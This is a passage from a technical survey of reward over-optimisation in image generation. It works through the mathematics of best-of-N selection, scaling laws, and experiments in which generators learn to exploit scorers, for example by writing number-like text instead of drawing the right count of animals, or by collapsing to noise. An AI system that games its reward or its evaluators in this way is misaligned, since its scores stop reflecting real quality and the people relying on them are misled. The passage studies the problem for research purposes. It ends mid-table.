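Now let 0.5% of the base model's images be exploits that outscore every ordinary image but have a goal value of −3. The ordinary images behave as before. Best-of-N chooses an exploit whenever the batch contains at least one, which happens with probability 1 − 0.995^N. If m(N) is the expected highest score among N ordinary images, the expected goal value of the chosen image is

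0.995^N · 0.5 m(N) − 3 · (1 − 0.995^N)

| N | KL (nats) | Score, no exploits | Goal, no exploits | Chance of choosing an exploit | Goal, with exploits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 1.03 | 0.51 | 2.0% | 0.44 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.77 | 0.88 | 7.7% | 0.58 |
| 64 | 3.17 | 2.34 | 1.17 | 27% | 0.03 |
| 128 | 3.86 | 2.59 | 1.30 | 47% | −0.74 |

The average goal value of the chosen image peaks at about 0.59 just before N = 16. By N = 64, nearly all the benefit is gone, and at N = 128 the chosen image is on average much worse than a random one. The average score of the chosen image rises throughout. The benefit of extra draws grows roughly with the square root of log N, while the chance of drawing an exploit at first grows almost in proportion to N. If exploits were ten times rarer, the peak would move to about N = 90 and reach 1.05.

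Ordinary validation would hardly detect these exploits. They reduce the scorer's accuracy on random pairs from 66.7% to 66.0%, and a sample of 100 images has a 61% chance of containing none of them.

*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) gives a general condition for the peak. Let g(u) be the average goal value of images at score rank u. Best-of-N then has an expected goal value of ∫ g(u) N u^(N−1) du, and setting the derivative with respect to N to zero gives

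∫₀¹ g(u) · (1 + N log u) · u^(N−1) du = 0

The bracket is positive only for ranks above e^(−1/N), or the top 6% of images at N = 16 and the top 0.8% at N = 128. The curve rises as long as the images in that top slice are better, on a weighted average, than those below it. In the example, exploits make up nearly two-thirds of the slice at N = 128.

A downturn doesn't require a separate group of exploits. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) considers right and wrong answers whose scores both follow normal distributions. If right answers score higher on average but wrong answers have more spread-out scores, best-of-N improves at first and later gets worse. The best wrong answer catches up with the best right one at roughly

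N* = exp( (μ_right − μ_wrong)² / (2 (σ_wrong − σ_right)²) )

where μ is the mean score of each group and σ its standard deviation. With a difference of 1 in the means and 0.5 in the standard deviations, N* is about 7. Reducing the difference in standard deviations to 0.3 moves it to about 260. N* only marks the scale of the turnover, and the exact peak can lie elsewhere. Even so, the example shows how hard it would be to predict a safe N from average accuracy, because a small difference in spread changes the answer so much.

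### The laws measured on language models

In 2022, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* measured gold curves for language models. A scorer with 6 billion parameters supplied the gold scores in place of human raters. It also labelled the comparisons used to train the proxies, which had between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. With d = √KL, the gold score followed one law for best-of-N and another for reinforcement learning:

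R_bon(d) = d · (α − β d)

R_RL(d) = d · (α − β log d)

The constants α and β depend on the proxy and differ between the two methods. The best-of-N law, fitted to data up to N = 1,000, correctly predicted the results up to N = 60,000. For reinforcement learning, the formula probably fails near d = 0, where its slope is infinite.

The square root appears because, when scores are normally distributed, the score gain from selection rises almost linearly with d. In the worked case without exploits, the gain divided by d is 1.30 at N = 16 and 1.32 at N = 128. Mroueh proved that no method can gain more than √2 · σ · d when the base model's scores have standard deviation σ and tails no heavier than a normal distribution's. Regressional error alone would make the gold line less steep but leave it straight, while the βd term bends it downwards. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* attributes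 that bend mainly to extremal Goodhart, and finds that β shrinks as the proxy gets larger.

Under the best-of-N law, the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting level at twice that distance, where the KL divergence is four times as large. If the peak were at N = 16, some gain would remain until about N = 4,200, whereas in the exploit example the gain is nearly all gone by N = 64. A smooth law fitted to one set of scorers therefore offers little protection against a scorer with a distinct group of exploits.

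The same d can mean very different amounts of optimisation in different methods, because KL divergence measures every change to the outputs, including changes that affect neither score nor goal. Reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-N to reach a similar score, and it peaked at a higher gold score. The two methods looked much more alike when the experimenters plotted gold score against proxy score instead.

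The 2022 experiments found that more training data gave better gold scores, but they did not find a simple rule for how much better. In September 2026, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, proposed one. The achievable gain grows like √min(log M, K), where M is the number of comparisons used to train the proxy and K is the KL budget, the maximum average divergence from the base model. Their fuller bound is

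gain ≤ σ · √( 2 · min{ K, log(1 + 2pM) } )

Here σ is the standard deviation of the goal and p is the fraction of all possible responses that suit a given prompt.

The proof bounds the gain in two ways, one from the budget and one from the data. For the first, the base model samples responses without information about which are good, so a standard inequality limits the gain from moving K nats away from it to K/t + tσ²/2, for every positive t. Minimising this over t gives σ√(2K). For the second, M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, of which about 2pM suit the prompt, and in this setup the comparisons provide no information about any other response. The gain is therefore at most that of picking the best of about 2pM normal draws, which gives the logarithm in the formula.

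Aouad and colleagues also show that the law is achievable up to a constant factor. They compare every pair in a set of about √(2M) responses to rank the set, then choose a high-ranked response that suits the prompt. The same law holds for noisy labels that follow the Bradley-Terry model.

To test the law, they used a gold scorer with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. They varied M from 600 to 300,000 and recorded the peak gold gain over all N up to 8,192, on 128 new prompts. A straight line in √log M explained between 94.7% and 99.2% of the variation in peak gain, compared with 80% or less for √M and 57% or less for M. They got much the same result when they replaced best-of-N with an idealised form of KL-penalised reinforcement learning.

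The evidence for the square root is weaker than those figures suggest. Over this 500-fold range of M, √log M rises by only about 40%, and a straight line in log M fitted nearly as well, or even slightly better for the smallest proxy with noisy labels. The experiments do show that returns to more comparisons diminish very quickly. If the gain were exactly proportional to √log M, doubling it would require raising M to its fourth power.

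Both the 2022 laws and the 2026 law come from experiments on text. The KL formula and the estimator apply to images without change, but the constants and even the shapes of the curves may differ, so they have to be measured on images. The 2026 law also rests on a model in which comparing two responses gives no information about any others. Image scorers generalise from features such as colour and composition, so they may need less data than the model implies when those features are reliable, but their data may mislead them when the features are unreliable. The law describes the best achievable gain, so it can't be used to predict the N at which a particular scorer will fail.

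### When errors have heavy tails

Extreme errors are much rarer under a normal distribution than under a heavy-tailed one, whose upper tail shrinks more slowly than any exponential. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved that a KL limit can be useless when the score's errors are heavy-tailed, because some ways of changing the generator then raise the average score without limit while the KL divergence stays close to zero and the goal doesn't improve.

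Suppose, for example, that the chance of a score above x is 1/x³, so one output in a billion scores above 1,000. Changing the generator so that one output in a thousand does adds at least 1 to the average score. The KL divergence from the original generator is only 0.013 nats, and 99.9% of the outputs are the same as before. With normally distributed scores, the same change would require a divergence of about 500 nats.

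Best-of-N can't make that change, because with N = 128 an output that had a one-in-a-billion chance of appearing has at most a 128-in-a-billion chance of being selected. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) likewise finds that best-of-N avoids the severe form of the problem. It shows that, for a broad class of heavy-tailed scores, the average score grows no faster than a power of log N.

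That result limits the score but does not guarantee any gain in the goal. Kwa and colleagues also considered choosing only outputs that score above some threshold. Best-of-N is similar, since it selects from roughly the top 1/N. If the score is merit plus an independent error with a sufficiently heavier tail, the average merit of the chosen outputs returns to the base model's average as the threshold rises, because a very high score is most likely the result of an extreme error rather than high merit. The goal curve would therefore rise and then fall back towards its starting level. If the independent errors instead have light enough tails and merit has no upper limit, average merit keeps growing.

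Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in openly available text scorers. The scores of 16,000 responses from a chat model were approximately normal, and a search for extreme inputs found only modest scores. These results suggest light-tailed errors, though neither test could rule out rare extremes. Light-tailed, independent errors should not cause a downturn, but *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* reported one. Kwa and colleagues' preferred explanation is that error and merit are not independent, because the features that produce a large overrating may also make the output worse. The exploits in the worked example have this property.

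Bounded scores, such as cosines and VQAScore, rule out the unlimited growth, but the goal can still fall, because the exploit example works equally well with a bounded score. Mroueh's analysis guarantees that if the score never differs from the goal by more than ε, their gains can't differ by more than 2ε at any N. However, an exploit with a score of 4 and a goal value of −3 makes ε at least 7, so the bound is at least 14, which is too loose to be useful.

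### What a rising proxy curve leaves open

The average maximum of N scores can't fall as N grows, whatever the scores measure. A program that assigned each image a random number would also produce a rising best-of-N curve. Win rates judged by the same score used to pick the image can also rise without the images getting better. Beirami and colleagues show that, by that score, the chosen image beats a fresh random one at most N/(N+1) of the time, and exactly that often when there are no ties. Random numbers would therefore give a win rate of 94% at N = 16 and 99% at N = 128.

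You can't tell whether the goal has turned down even from the exact shape of the proxy curve. If we change only the goal values of the top-scoring 0.5% of images to −3 in the worked case without exploits, the proxy curve stays the same because the scores haven't changed, but the goal curve now peaks and falls. A sudden upward bend in the proxy curve may indicate a separate group of images with very high scores, but those could be exploits or the best pictures the generator can make.

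Some methods try to work from scores alone. *Best-of-Tails* (2026) estimates the shape of the upper tail for each prompt and adjusts how strongly to trust the highest scores. This is sensible, but both cases in the relabelled example have the same tail, so the method would treat them alike. *Whether or Where?* (2026) instead compares score rank with true quality among the top scorers in a fixed pool, which requires labelled outcomes.

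Those labels come from the judge's curve, but an automatic judge can make the same mistakes as the picker. In *WebGPT*, the judge was a second scorer trained on a different part of the data. It predicted human preferences well up to N = 64 but, according to the appendix, is expected to become over-optimised too at large enough N. Two scorers trained in the same way on similar data are likely to overrate some of the same outputs. When they do, the judge's curve rises along with the picker's.

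Human judges avoid that problem, and selection helps them find more exploits per image they rate. In the exploit example, 100 random images would contain no exploit 61% of the time, whereas the images selected for 100 prompts at N = 128 would include about 47 with exploits. Generating and scoring the 12,800 candidates takes computing time but no extra human ratings.

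## What happens when such a score picks the best of many images?

Experiments with image generators show milder effects than the exploit example. When a score is used to pick the best of many images, that score rises and independent measures usually rise too, though by less. The clearest losses are in variety and in qualities that the score doesn't measure. Most of this evidence comes from automatic judges, which can themselves score the selected images wrongly.

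### Picking by classifier on ImageNet

Ma, Tong and colleagues (2025), a different team from the one that built HPSv3, treated best-of-N as a search over starting noise in *Inference-Time Scaling for Diffusion Models beyond Scaling Denoising Steps*. Their sampler added no randomness after the start, so each starting noise gave one image. They first used a generator that was trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and that takes a class label, such as a breed of dog, instead of a prompt.

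They tried two models for scoring images. One was CLIP used as a classifier, which compares the image's vector with a text vector for each class. The other was DINO, an image encoder trained without captions, with a classification layer on top. For each final image, they sampled up to 256 starting noises, generated an image from each, and kept the one with the highest score for the requested class.

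They then judged sets of 50,000 selected images. The Inception Score, which is high when a standard classifier labels images confidently and the labels vary across the set, kept rising as the search grew. But the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares the mean and covariance of image features with those of real photographs, suddenly began to worsen past a certain amount of search. Precision, roughly the share of generated images that resemble real ones, rose while recall, roughly the share of real images that the generated set covers, fell. Ma and colleagues describe this as a loss of variance that ends in mode collapse. They call it verifier hacking, where "verifier" means the picker.

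The rise in Inception Score is weak evidence that the images improved, because the score comes from a classifier and a classifier also chose the images. Both favour typical, easily recognised members of a class. The requested labels also guarantee a mix of classes, so the score can stay high even when all the dogs of one breed look alike. Precision is better evidence that individual images stayed realistic.

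Variety fell because the picker scored each image separately. If a classifier is most confident about retrievers that face the camera, it will select that pose every time. When the researchers selected images using FID itself, adding whichever candidates brought the whole set closest to the real photographs, FID improved with more search. This isn't a practical method, because FID was also the final measure, but it shows that selection needn't reduce variety if the score applies to the whole set.

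Their remedy was local search. Best-of-N draws from the entire noise space, so it can quickly find images that the picker scores too highly. Zero-order search starts from one random noise, tries a few close neighbours, moves to the best of them and repeats. A related method, search over paths, adds fresh noise to partly finished images and keeps the most promising continuations. Each search stays near its own random start, so the finished images keep some of the variety of those starts. Both methods reduced the FID problem while still raising the Inception Score. When the researchers let zero-order search take larger steps, FID began to worsen again.

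### Four pickers for text prompts

Ma and colleagues tested text-to-image generation with FLUX.1-dev on the 200 prompts of the DrawBench benchmark, searching up to 96 candidates per prompt. They chose images using an aesthetic predictor that ignores the prompt, CLIPScore, ImageReward, or an ensemble that averaged each candidate's rank under those three. The language model Gemini 1.5 Flash separately graded the chosen images from 0 to 100 on accuracy to the prompt, originality, visual quality, consistency and emotional resonance.

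| Picker | Aesthetic score | CLIPScore | ImageReward | Gemini grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.79 | 0.71 | 0.97 | 84.29 |
| Aesthetic | 6.38 | 0.69 | 0.99 | 86.04 |
| CLIPScore | 5.68 | 0.82 | 1.22 | 86.15 |
| ImageReward | 5.81 | 0.74 | 1.58 | 87.09 |
| Ensemble | 6.06 | 0.77 | 1.41 | 88.18 |

Choosing by aesthetic score lowered CLIPScore by about 3%, and choosing by CLIPScore lowered the aesthetic score by about 2%. These losses are small, and Gemini's grade rose with every selection method. The ensemble came second on each of the three scores and first on Gemini's grade, as one would expect if averaging cancels some of the errors that the scorers don't share.

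When the ensemble picked the images, the grade kept rising with more search, from 85.17 after 4 iterations to 86.42 after 16 and 88.08 after 64. Almost all the improvement came from originality, emotional resonance and accuracy. Visual quality rose by about half a point, and consistency did not improve. Gemini served as a proxy for human preferences, and the paper reports no human ratings to confirm that the two agree.

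A second benchmark, T2I-CompBench, checks whether colours, shapes, textures, positions and counts match the prompt. Choosing images by aesthetic score lowered results in five of six categories, with texture falling from 0.629 to 0.583. This is unsurprising, because the aesthetic predictor does not take the prompt as input. Choosing by ImageReward gave the best results in all six categories. The ensemble did slightly worse, which the researchers attribute to its aesthetic component.

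Some of ImageReward's lead may arise because the benchmark scores colour, shape and texture with a version of BLIP, the model on which ImageReward is built. But ImageReward also led on positions and counts, which the benchmark scores with a separate object detector. *Visual Autoregressive Models Beat Diffusion Models on Inference Time Scaling* (2025), which studies a different type of generator, also reports the best results and least hacking on such tasks with ImageReward and LLaVA-OneVision, a vision-language model.

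For all four pickers, best-of-N received a higher Gemini grade on DrawBench than either local search method. With the ensemble, best-of-N scored 88.18, while the local methods scored 87.25 and 86.84. The experiment kept one image per prompt and didn't measure variety across the set, so it couldn't detect the benefit that local search was meant to provide.

### ImageReward as picker and judge

ImageReward looks worse in the experiments in *Flash-BoN* (Rawal, Shirkavand and colleagues, 2026). The method generates many drafts with little compute, then finishes only the selected one at full quality. The experiments gave a small generator, Wan2.1 1.3B, up to 300 seconds per prompt. When images were selected by ImageReward, their average ImageReward score jumped from 0.331 to about 1.22 within the first batch of candidates and then stayed flat. Images selected by HPSv3 and VQAScore reached only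 about 0.65 and 0.59 on ImageReward.

Rawal and colleagues report a 270% gain for ImageReward, compared with 40% for HPSv3 and 26% for VQAScore, when each score was used both to pick the images and to evaluate them. The 270% shouldn't be taken literally, because ImageReward learns from score differences and its zero point is therefore arbitrary. Adding 10 to every score would leave all its choices unchanged but reduce the gain to about 9%. Comparing results on a single scale, 1.22 against 0.65 and 0.59, is more informative. About two-thirds of the rise in ImageReward score disappears when another scorer is used to pick the images.

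The flat curve is also unusual, because the expected maximum of normally distributed scores would rise from 1.42 standard deviations above average at N = 8 to 2.34 at N = 64. The researchers suggest that ImageReward identifies a narrow band of preferred images early and gives nearly identical scores to later candidates. If so, the later candidates add little optimisation pressure, and any harm should already be visible after the first batch. ImageReward can give scores above this plateau, as it did in the FLUX experiment, where it reached 1.58.

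They also observed that the images ImageReward selected tended towards one narrow aesthetic style whatever the prompt, while other pickers' selections were more varied. This is a visual impression, not backed by a count or a diversity score. They illustrate a different failure with the prompt "a plate without a banana but with two apples". ImageReward selected a picture containing a banana, and that picture had by far the highest ImageReward score of all the pickers' selections. One example can't show how often this happens, but it does show why a scorer's selections shouldn't be evaluated using that same scorer.

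A method that doesn't use ImageReward can also do worse on it than on other scorers. *Can We Predict The Human Preference For Text-to-Image Content Prior To Generation* (2026) tested three predictors that choose starting noise before any image exists. HPS v2, HPSv3 and PickScore each scored the resulting image higher than an ordinary one for at least half of 100 prompts. For all three predictors, ImageReward scored the ordinary image higher on more than half of the prompts. Without human ratings, it is unclear which scorers were right.

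Tied grades can also limit what selection achieves. When a vision-language model graded candidates on a coarse whole-number scale, Rawal and colleagues found ties for the top grade on more than 80% of prompts, and ties among 20 or more candidates on roughly 30%. To break these ties, the researchers added head-to-head comparisons among the leading candidates, which improved the final choice.

Their results also suggest a drawback of local search. At equal running time on one benchmark, plain best-of-N had a time-averaged score of 0.65 with the small generator, while zero-order search had 0.52. Across methods and generators, more varied pools of candidates correlated with better final scores (0.75), but faster methods also produce more candidates, so it is harder to tell whether variety itself helped. Local search may keep the finished images for many prompts different from one another while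 leaving fewer real alternatives for any one prompt.

### Weak pickers and missing candidates

A disappointing best-of-N result can mean that the picker missed a good image or that none of the N images was good. Bhatnagar (2026) separates these explanations in *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?* (November 2026), asking how many images from Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium (SD3.5-M) are worth one image from a version trained by reinforcement learning. The trained version comes from Flow-GRPO and was trained with a reward based on GenEval, an automatic test of objects, counts, colours and positions.

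The 398 test prompts follow GenEval's templates, as in "a photo of a crown right of a sunflower". Of these, 258 use objects that the reward can recognise and 140 use other everyday objects. An image counts as correct only if two automatic judges both pass it. One judge is a vision-language model (VLM) that answers separate questions about the parts of the prompt. The other, the detector judge, locates objects and applies GenEval's rules. The main practical picker is a VLM from another model family that answers one yes-or-no question about whether the image shows the prompt. Bhatnagar fixed this picker, the main test and N = 16 before generating any test images.

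The table gives the percentage of prompts with a correct image.

| Image | Known objects | New objects | All prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| One from SD3.5-M | 27.2 | 67.1 | 41.2 |
| Best of 16, PickScore | 31.7 | 73.9 | 46.5 |
| Best of 16, CLIPScore | 33.3 | 72.7 | 47.2 |
| Best of 16, VLM picker | 46.0 | 82.3 | 58.8 |
| Best of 16, perfect picker | 67.0 | 91.4 | 75.6 |
| One from the trained version | 54.6 | 92.8 | 68.0 |

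The perfect picker uses the judges' verdicts to choose a correct image whenever there is one, so it fails only on the 24.4% of prompts where none of the 16 images is correct. CLIPScore missed an available correct image on 28.4% of all prompts, and the VLM picker did so on 16.8%. Perfect selection would have raised accuracy by 34 points over a single image. The VLM picker achieved about half of that gain, while CLIPScore and PickScore each achieved about a sixth.

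Choosing images by CLIPScore or PickScore therefore did no harm on average, but it helped little. These prompts test things that CLIP-type scorers confuse, such as which object has which colour, so the scores may help more with simpler prompts. The judges also ignored how attractive the pictures were, which affects the preferences that PickScore predicts.

Larger versions of the VLM picker helped only slightly, reaching 61.8% with 14 billion parameters and 59.6% with 38 billion, compared with 58.8% for the 8-billion version. Combining scorers gave mixed results, despite the ensemble's success on DrawBench. Adding PickScore to the VLM's score reduced accuracy to about 51%, presumably because PickScore outweighed the VLM's more useful signal. When Bhatnagar combined the VLM picker with the VLM judge and let only the detector judge decide, accuracy rose from 60.8% to 64.7%.

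The lack of a correct candidate was mainly a problem on the 79 prompts that specify a position. With 16 images, the perfect picker succeeded on 58.1% of those prompts and 79.9% of the others. A single image from the trained version succeeded on 78.0% of the position prompts and 65.5% of the others. Bhatnagar also found 20 prompts that the trained version solved and the base model missed in 128 attempts. The base model solved ten of these when given 1,024 attempts, but correct pictures were too rare for any picker to help much. Most of the remaining ten prompts combined a position with unusual colours, such as a green laptop to the left of a pink pizza.

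In a further check, a person looked through up to eight base images for each prompt until they found a correct one. They found one for 79.1% of all prompts but only 51.9% of position prompts. People rated the perfect picker's choice from the same eight images correct for 69.8% of all prompts, so even a picker that is perfect by the judges' standards misses some good images. This gap is probably slightly overstated, because a labeller who sees several images has several chances to accept a wrong one by mistake.

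### How judges misread selected images

The two automatic judges disagreed about whether best-of-16 had matched the trained version, so Bhatnagar asked people to judge the VLM picker's choice and one random image from the trained version for each prompt, without knowing which was which. The automatic judges rated the same 796 images.

| Judge | VLM picker's choice correct | Trained version correct | Difference in points |
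|---|---|---|---|
| People | 70.4% | 75.9% | −5.5 |
| Detector judge | 59.5% | 70.4% | −10.8 |
| VLM judge | 77.1% | 76.6% | +0.5 |

The detector judge made the trained version's lead look larger than it was because it rejected more of the base model's correct images. It passed 89.7% of the correct images from the trained version but only 78.9% of the correct images selected from the base model. Most of this difference came from its colour check, which uses the same CLIP colour classifier as the training reward. The trained generator may therefore have learned to produce colours that the classifier classifies easily. Much of the difference remained when SigLIP replaced that classifier, so the shared classifier explains only part of it.

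The VLM judge made the opposite mistake. It recognised 95.0% of the correct images from both sources, but it also passed 34.7% of the wrong selected images, compared with 18.8% of the wrong images from the trained version. Selection can explain this difference, because another VLM had ranked each selected image above 15 others. If a selected image is still wrong, its fault is likely to be one that VLMs overlook. One wrong selected image that the VLM judge passed shows a mouse lying in a bowl.

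Other VLM judges had the same problem. One from another family passed 32.2% of the wrong selected images and 17.7% of the wrong trained ones. A judge four times as large as the original passed 33.1% and 14.6%. In a second human check with new random draws, the original judge passed 40.9% of the wrong selected images and 6.7% of the wrong trained ones. Requiring a more confident "yes" lowered these rates only to 40.0% and 5.6%. A judge's accuracy on random images is therefore a poor guide to its accuracy after selection, and a judge used to check a rising score needs to be calibrated on the selected images themselves.

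The second check followed a plan fixed in advance, and people again found best-of-16 behind, by 6.5 points (95% interval 2.0 to 11.1). The VLM judge's error was clear in both checks, but the detector judge's error in the second could have been due to chance. Two researchers supplied nearly all the labels in these checks, and most images had only one label, but the two agreed on 98 of the 100 images they both judged in the first check.

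The human ratings cover only one base model and prompts from fixed templates, and they measure correctness, not visual quality. The only evidence on visual quality comes from automatic scores. The VLM picker's choices had about the same average aesthetic score as random images (5.45 in the first check) and a slightly higher PickScore. People did not rate the images chosen by CLIPScore or PickScore, so the evidence for those pickers' low accuracy comes only from the two automatic judges.

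### Does the goal fall as N grows?

With the VLM picker, accuracy according to the two automatic judges rose from 58.8% at N = 16 to 60.3% at N = 32. The only visible decline in that range was on prompts with new objects, where accuracy peaked at N = 20 and was 0.6 points lower at N = 32. This is too little to count as evidence of a downturn, because the difference is less than one prompt in 140 and, with only 32 images per prompt, the N = 32 figure depends on a single winner from each pool.

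Bhatnagar tested 156 hard prompts up to N = 128. Accuracy with the VLM picker rose from 5.4% for a single image to 30.9%, levelling off at about N = 120. The perfect picker reached 76.9%, so on 46% of these prompts a wrong image outscored every correct one. These wrong images had little chance to lower accuracy as N grew, because a single image was so rarely correct. Prompts that the generator usually gets right would be a more sensitive test for a downturn.

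Another of Bhatnagar's checks comes closest to a human-judged gain curve. People judged the perfect picker's choices at several values of N. Here the automatic verdict is the proxy and human judgment is the gold score. The table gives the percentage of prompts with a correct image by each standard. The automatic figure for N = 32 combines the study's separate results for position prompts and other prompts.

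| N | Both automatic judges | People |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41.2 | 58.0 |
| 8 | 68.8 | 69.8 |
| 16 | 75.6 | 72.9 |
| 32 | 80.7 | 74.4 |

The proxy gained 39 points and the human judgment 16, and both curves were still rising. The automatic judges underrated a single random image but overrated the best of 32. The test puts only mild pressure on the proxy, because the picker keeps the first image that both judges pass. Adding candidates can't replace that image with one that exploits the scorer's flaws for a higher score, as it could with CLIPScore or ImageReward.

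A short literature search found no image study in which human ratings of the selected images fall as N grows. Such a fall could easily have gone unnoticed, because neither Ma and colleagues nor Rawal and colleagues report human ratings of their pickers' choices at different N. The measured falls are in variety on ImageNet and in qualities the picker doesn't score, such as correct textures when it scores aesthetics. In the available curves, the correctness of individual images improves more slowly as N grows but doesn't fall, at least up to N = 128. Bhatnagar cites an experiment in which using a VLM to pick the best of 2,048 images raised the automatic GenEval score of the generator SANA 1.5 from 0.81 to 0.96.

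## What happens to image quality when a generator is trained on the score?

Unlike best-of-N, reward fine-tuning can turn a rare exploit into a generator's usual output. In recent experiments with no penalty for drifting from the base model, generators trained to get object counts or written words right scored worse on separate measures of image quality. Generators trained on preference scores usually scored higher on related scorers, but their images still had visible faults. Nearly all of these measurements come from automatic judges.

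### Treating each denoising step as a decision

Reinforcement learning needs a series of actions and the probability of each one. *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning* (Black, Janner and colleagues, 2023) introduced DDPO, a method that treats each denoising step as an action. Given the prompt c and the current noisy image xₜ, the network predicts the mean of a normal distribution, and the sampler draws a slightly cleaner image xₜ₋₁ from that distribution. The program can then calculate exactly how likely that draw was. The reward is zero until the last step, when the scorer rates the finished image x₀.

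DDPO generates a batch of images and then changes the network's weights θ in the direction

average over the batch of r(x₀, c) · Σₜ ∇θ log p(xₜ₋₁ | xₜ, c)

Each term in the sum is the direction that makes one denoising step more likely. In practice, DDPO first subtracts the prompt's average reward from each image's reward and divides by the prompt's standard deviation. Training therefore makes all the steps that led to an above-average image more likely and those that led to a below-average image less likely. DDPO also works with rewards that have no gradient, such as file size. DPOK, which another team developed at the same time, used a similar method with ImageReward as the reward and a KL penalty, and mostly trained a separate model for each prompt.

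Flow models need a modification because they add no randomness after the starting noise. In *Flow-GRPO*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) added fresh noise at every step and adjusted the predicted velocity to compensate, so the images at each step keep the same overall distribution. They also generated training images in 10 steps instead of the usual 40, which made training more than four times as fast. *DanceGRPO* (2025) applies the same idea to diffusion and flow models. It uses a constant noise level and starts all the images in a group from the same noise, as Wang, Liang and colleagues explain in *GRPO-Guard* (2025).

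Both methods borrow Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) from language-model training. For each prompt, the generator makes a group of G images, and image i receives the advantage

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r₁, …, r_G)) / std(r₁, …, r_G)

Suppose four images score 0.26, 0.28, 0.30 and 0.32. Their advantages are −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34, so training makes the first two less likely and the last two more likely. Scores of 0.287, 0.289, 0.291 and 0.293 would give the same advantages. When the images in a group are about equally good, small errors in the scorer can therefore determine the whole update.

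GRPO also limits the size of each update. Let ρ be the probability of a denoising step under the new weights divided by its probability under the old ones. The training objective is

min( ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A )

where clip keeps ρ within the stated range. For an image with a positive advantage, the generator gains nothing by raising ρ above 1 + ε. This restrains single updates but not the total drift over thousands of them.

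### Sending the scorer's gradient through the sampler

Most scorers are neural networks, so a program can calculate how a small change to each pixel would change the score. Direct backpropagation uses this information. The program generates an image, scores it, and carries the gradient backwards through the denoising steps to the weights:

∇θ r(x₀, c) = (∂x₀/∂θ)ᵀ · ∇ₓ r(x₀, c)

The right-hand factor is the change to the pixels that would raise the score fastest, and the left-hand factor converts it into a change to the weights. *Finite Difference Flow Optimization for RL Post-Training of Text-to-Image Models* (2026) splits the result into one contribution per denoising step. Each contribution begins with a "gradient image", the change to the noisy picture at that step that would raise the final score.

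*Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards* (Clark, Vicol and colleagues, 2023) calls its version DRaFT. Backpropagating through all 50 steps of Stable Diffusion's sampler worked poorly because the gradients grew very large. Backpropagating through only the last step gave the best reward for the computing time. Because the network uses the same weights at every step, this still changed the whole process, including the early steps that settle the layout. ReFL instead stops at a random late step, predicts the finished picture in one jump and backpropagates from the score of that prediction. *Alignment and Safety of Diffusion Models via Reinforcement Learning and Reward Modeling* (2025) describes AlignProp, which also treats sampling as differentiable.

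Clark and colleagues maximised a predictor of aesthetic ratings more than 200 times faster with DRaFT, which uses the predictor's gradients, than with DDPO, which does not. The images improved at first, then collapsed to very similar high-scoring pictures.

### Does access to gradients make exploits easier to reach?

Reinforcement learning is probably less likely than gradient-based training to teach a generator to fool the scorer, because it can only encourage what the generator already produces. If a pixel pattern that fools the scorer never appears in a sample, the generator is never rewarded for it, whereas a gradient can point towards the pattern before any sample contains it. Clark and colleagues showed that a generator can learn such patterns when they trained one to make a classifier mistake pictures of other animals for cats. The animals kept most of their shape but acquired cat-like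 textures.

Kim and Sim (2026), in *Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models*, treat reward hacking under gradient training as a form of adversarial attack. They define the sharpness of a scorer r around the generated images as

S = average of [ r(x) − min over ‖ε‖ < ρ of r(x + ε) ]

Here ε is a small change to the picture and ρ is its maximum size. A high sharpness, S, means that tiny changes could remove much of the score, so the score probably depends on fragile details. During DRaFT training of Stable Diffusion 1.5 on HPS v2, S correlated at −0.80 with PickScore and −0.67 with ImageReward.

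Many quantities drift together over a training run, so those correlations are weak evidence of a cause. An experiment by Kim and Sim gives stronger evidence. Ordinary gradient training raised the HPS v2.1 score while other scores and visible quality got worse. When they instead trained on the lowest score in a small neighbourhood of each image, all the scores they compared improved. Fragile gradients therefore seem to cause some of the decline in this kind of training, but the experiment doesn't show that reinforcement learning would have avoided it.

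Reinforcement learning finds exploits even without gradients from the reward function. When Black and colleagues rewarded images that were hard to compress, the generator eventually produced nothing but noise. When they used a vision-language model to reward the right number of animals, the generator learned to add text resembling the number to the image. One image had "sixx ttutttas" written above eight turtles. Exploits like these can develop gradually, since slightly more legible writing may earn a slightly higher reward.

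In a milder test, Black and colleagues trained a generator on ImageReward and evaluated its images with the aesthetic predictor. For one of four prompts, "four wolves in the park", the aesthetic score began to drop within 25,000 scored images. They called the over-optimisation neither severe nor unreasonably fast.

The two routes are hard to compare from these results because a gradient method does far more optimisation in the same number of steps. They also concentrate optimisation on different denoising steps. DRaFT and ReFL usually send their gradients through the late steps, which *Directly Aligning the Full Diffusion Trajectory with Fine-Grained Human Preference* (2025) treats as especially prone to reward hacking. A fair test would train the same generator on the same scorer by both routes, stop at equal scores and ask people to compare the images. A literature search found no such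 experiment. The evidence supports the claim that gradient methods start exploiting the scorer sooner, but it doesn't show whether their images are worse at the same score.

### Better at the task, worse to look at

Liu and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium (SD3.5-M) with Flow-GRPO on three rewards. The first applied GenEval's rules, which for a counting prompt, for example, gave a reward of 1 minus the relative error in the number of objects. The second compared the words in the picture with those requested and subtracted a share of the reward for each wrong character. The third was PickScore.

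The main results come from training with a KL penalty, which prevented most of the damage. Runs without the penalty show the effect of the reward on its own. Four models scored the images: the aesthetic predictor, DeQA (an image-quality model), ImageReward, and UnifiedReward (a vision-language model trained to score images).

| Reward, no KL penalty | Task score | Aesthetic | DeQA | ImageReward | UnifiedReward |
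|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | – | 5.39 | 4.07 | 0.87 | 3.33 |
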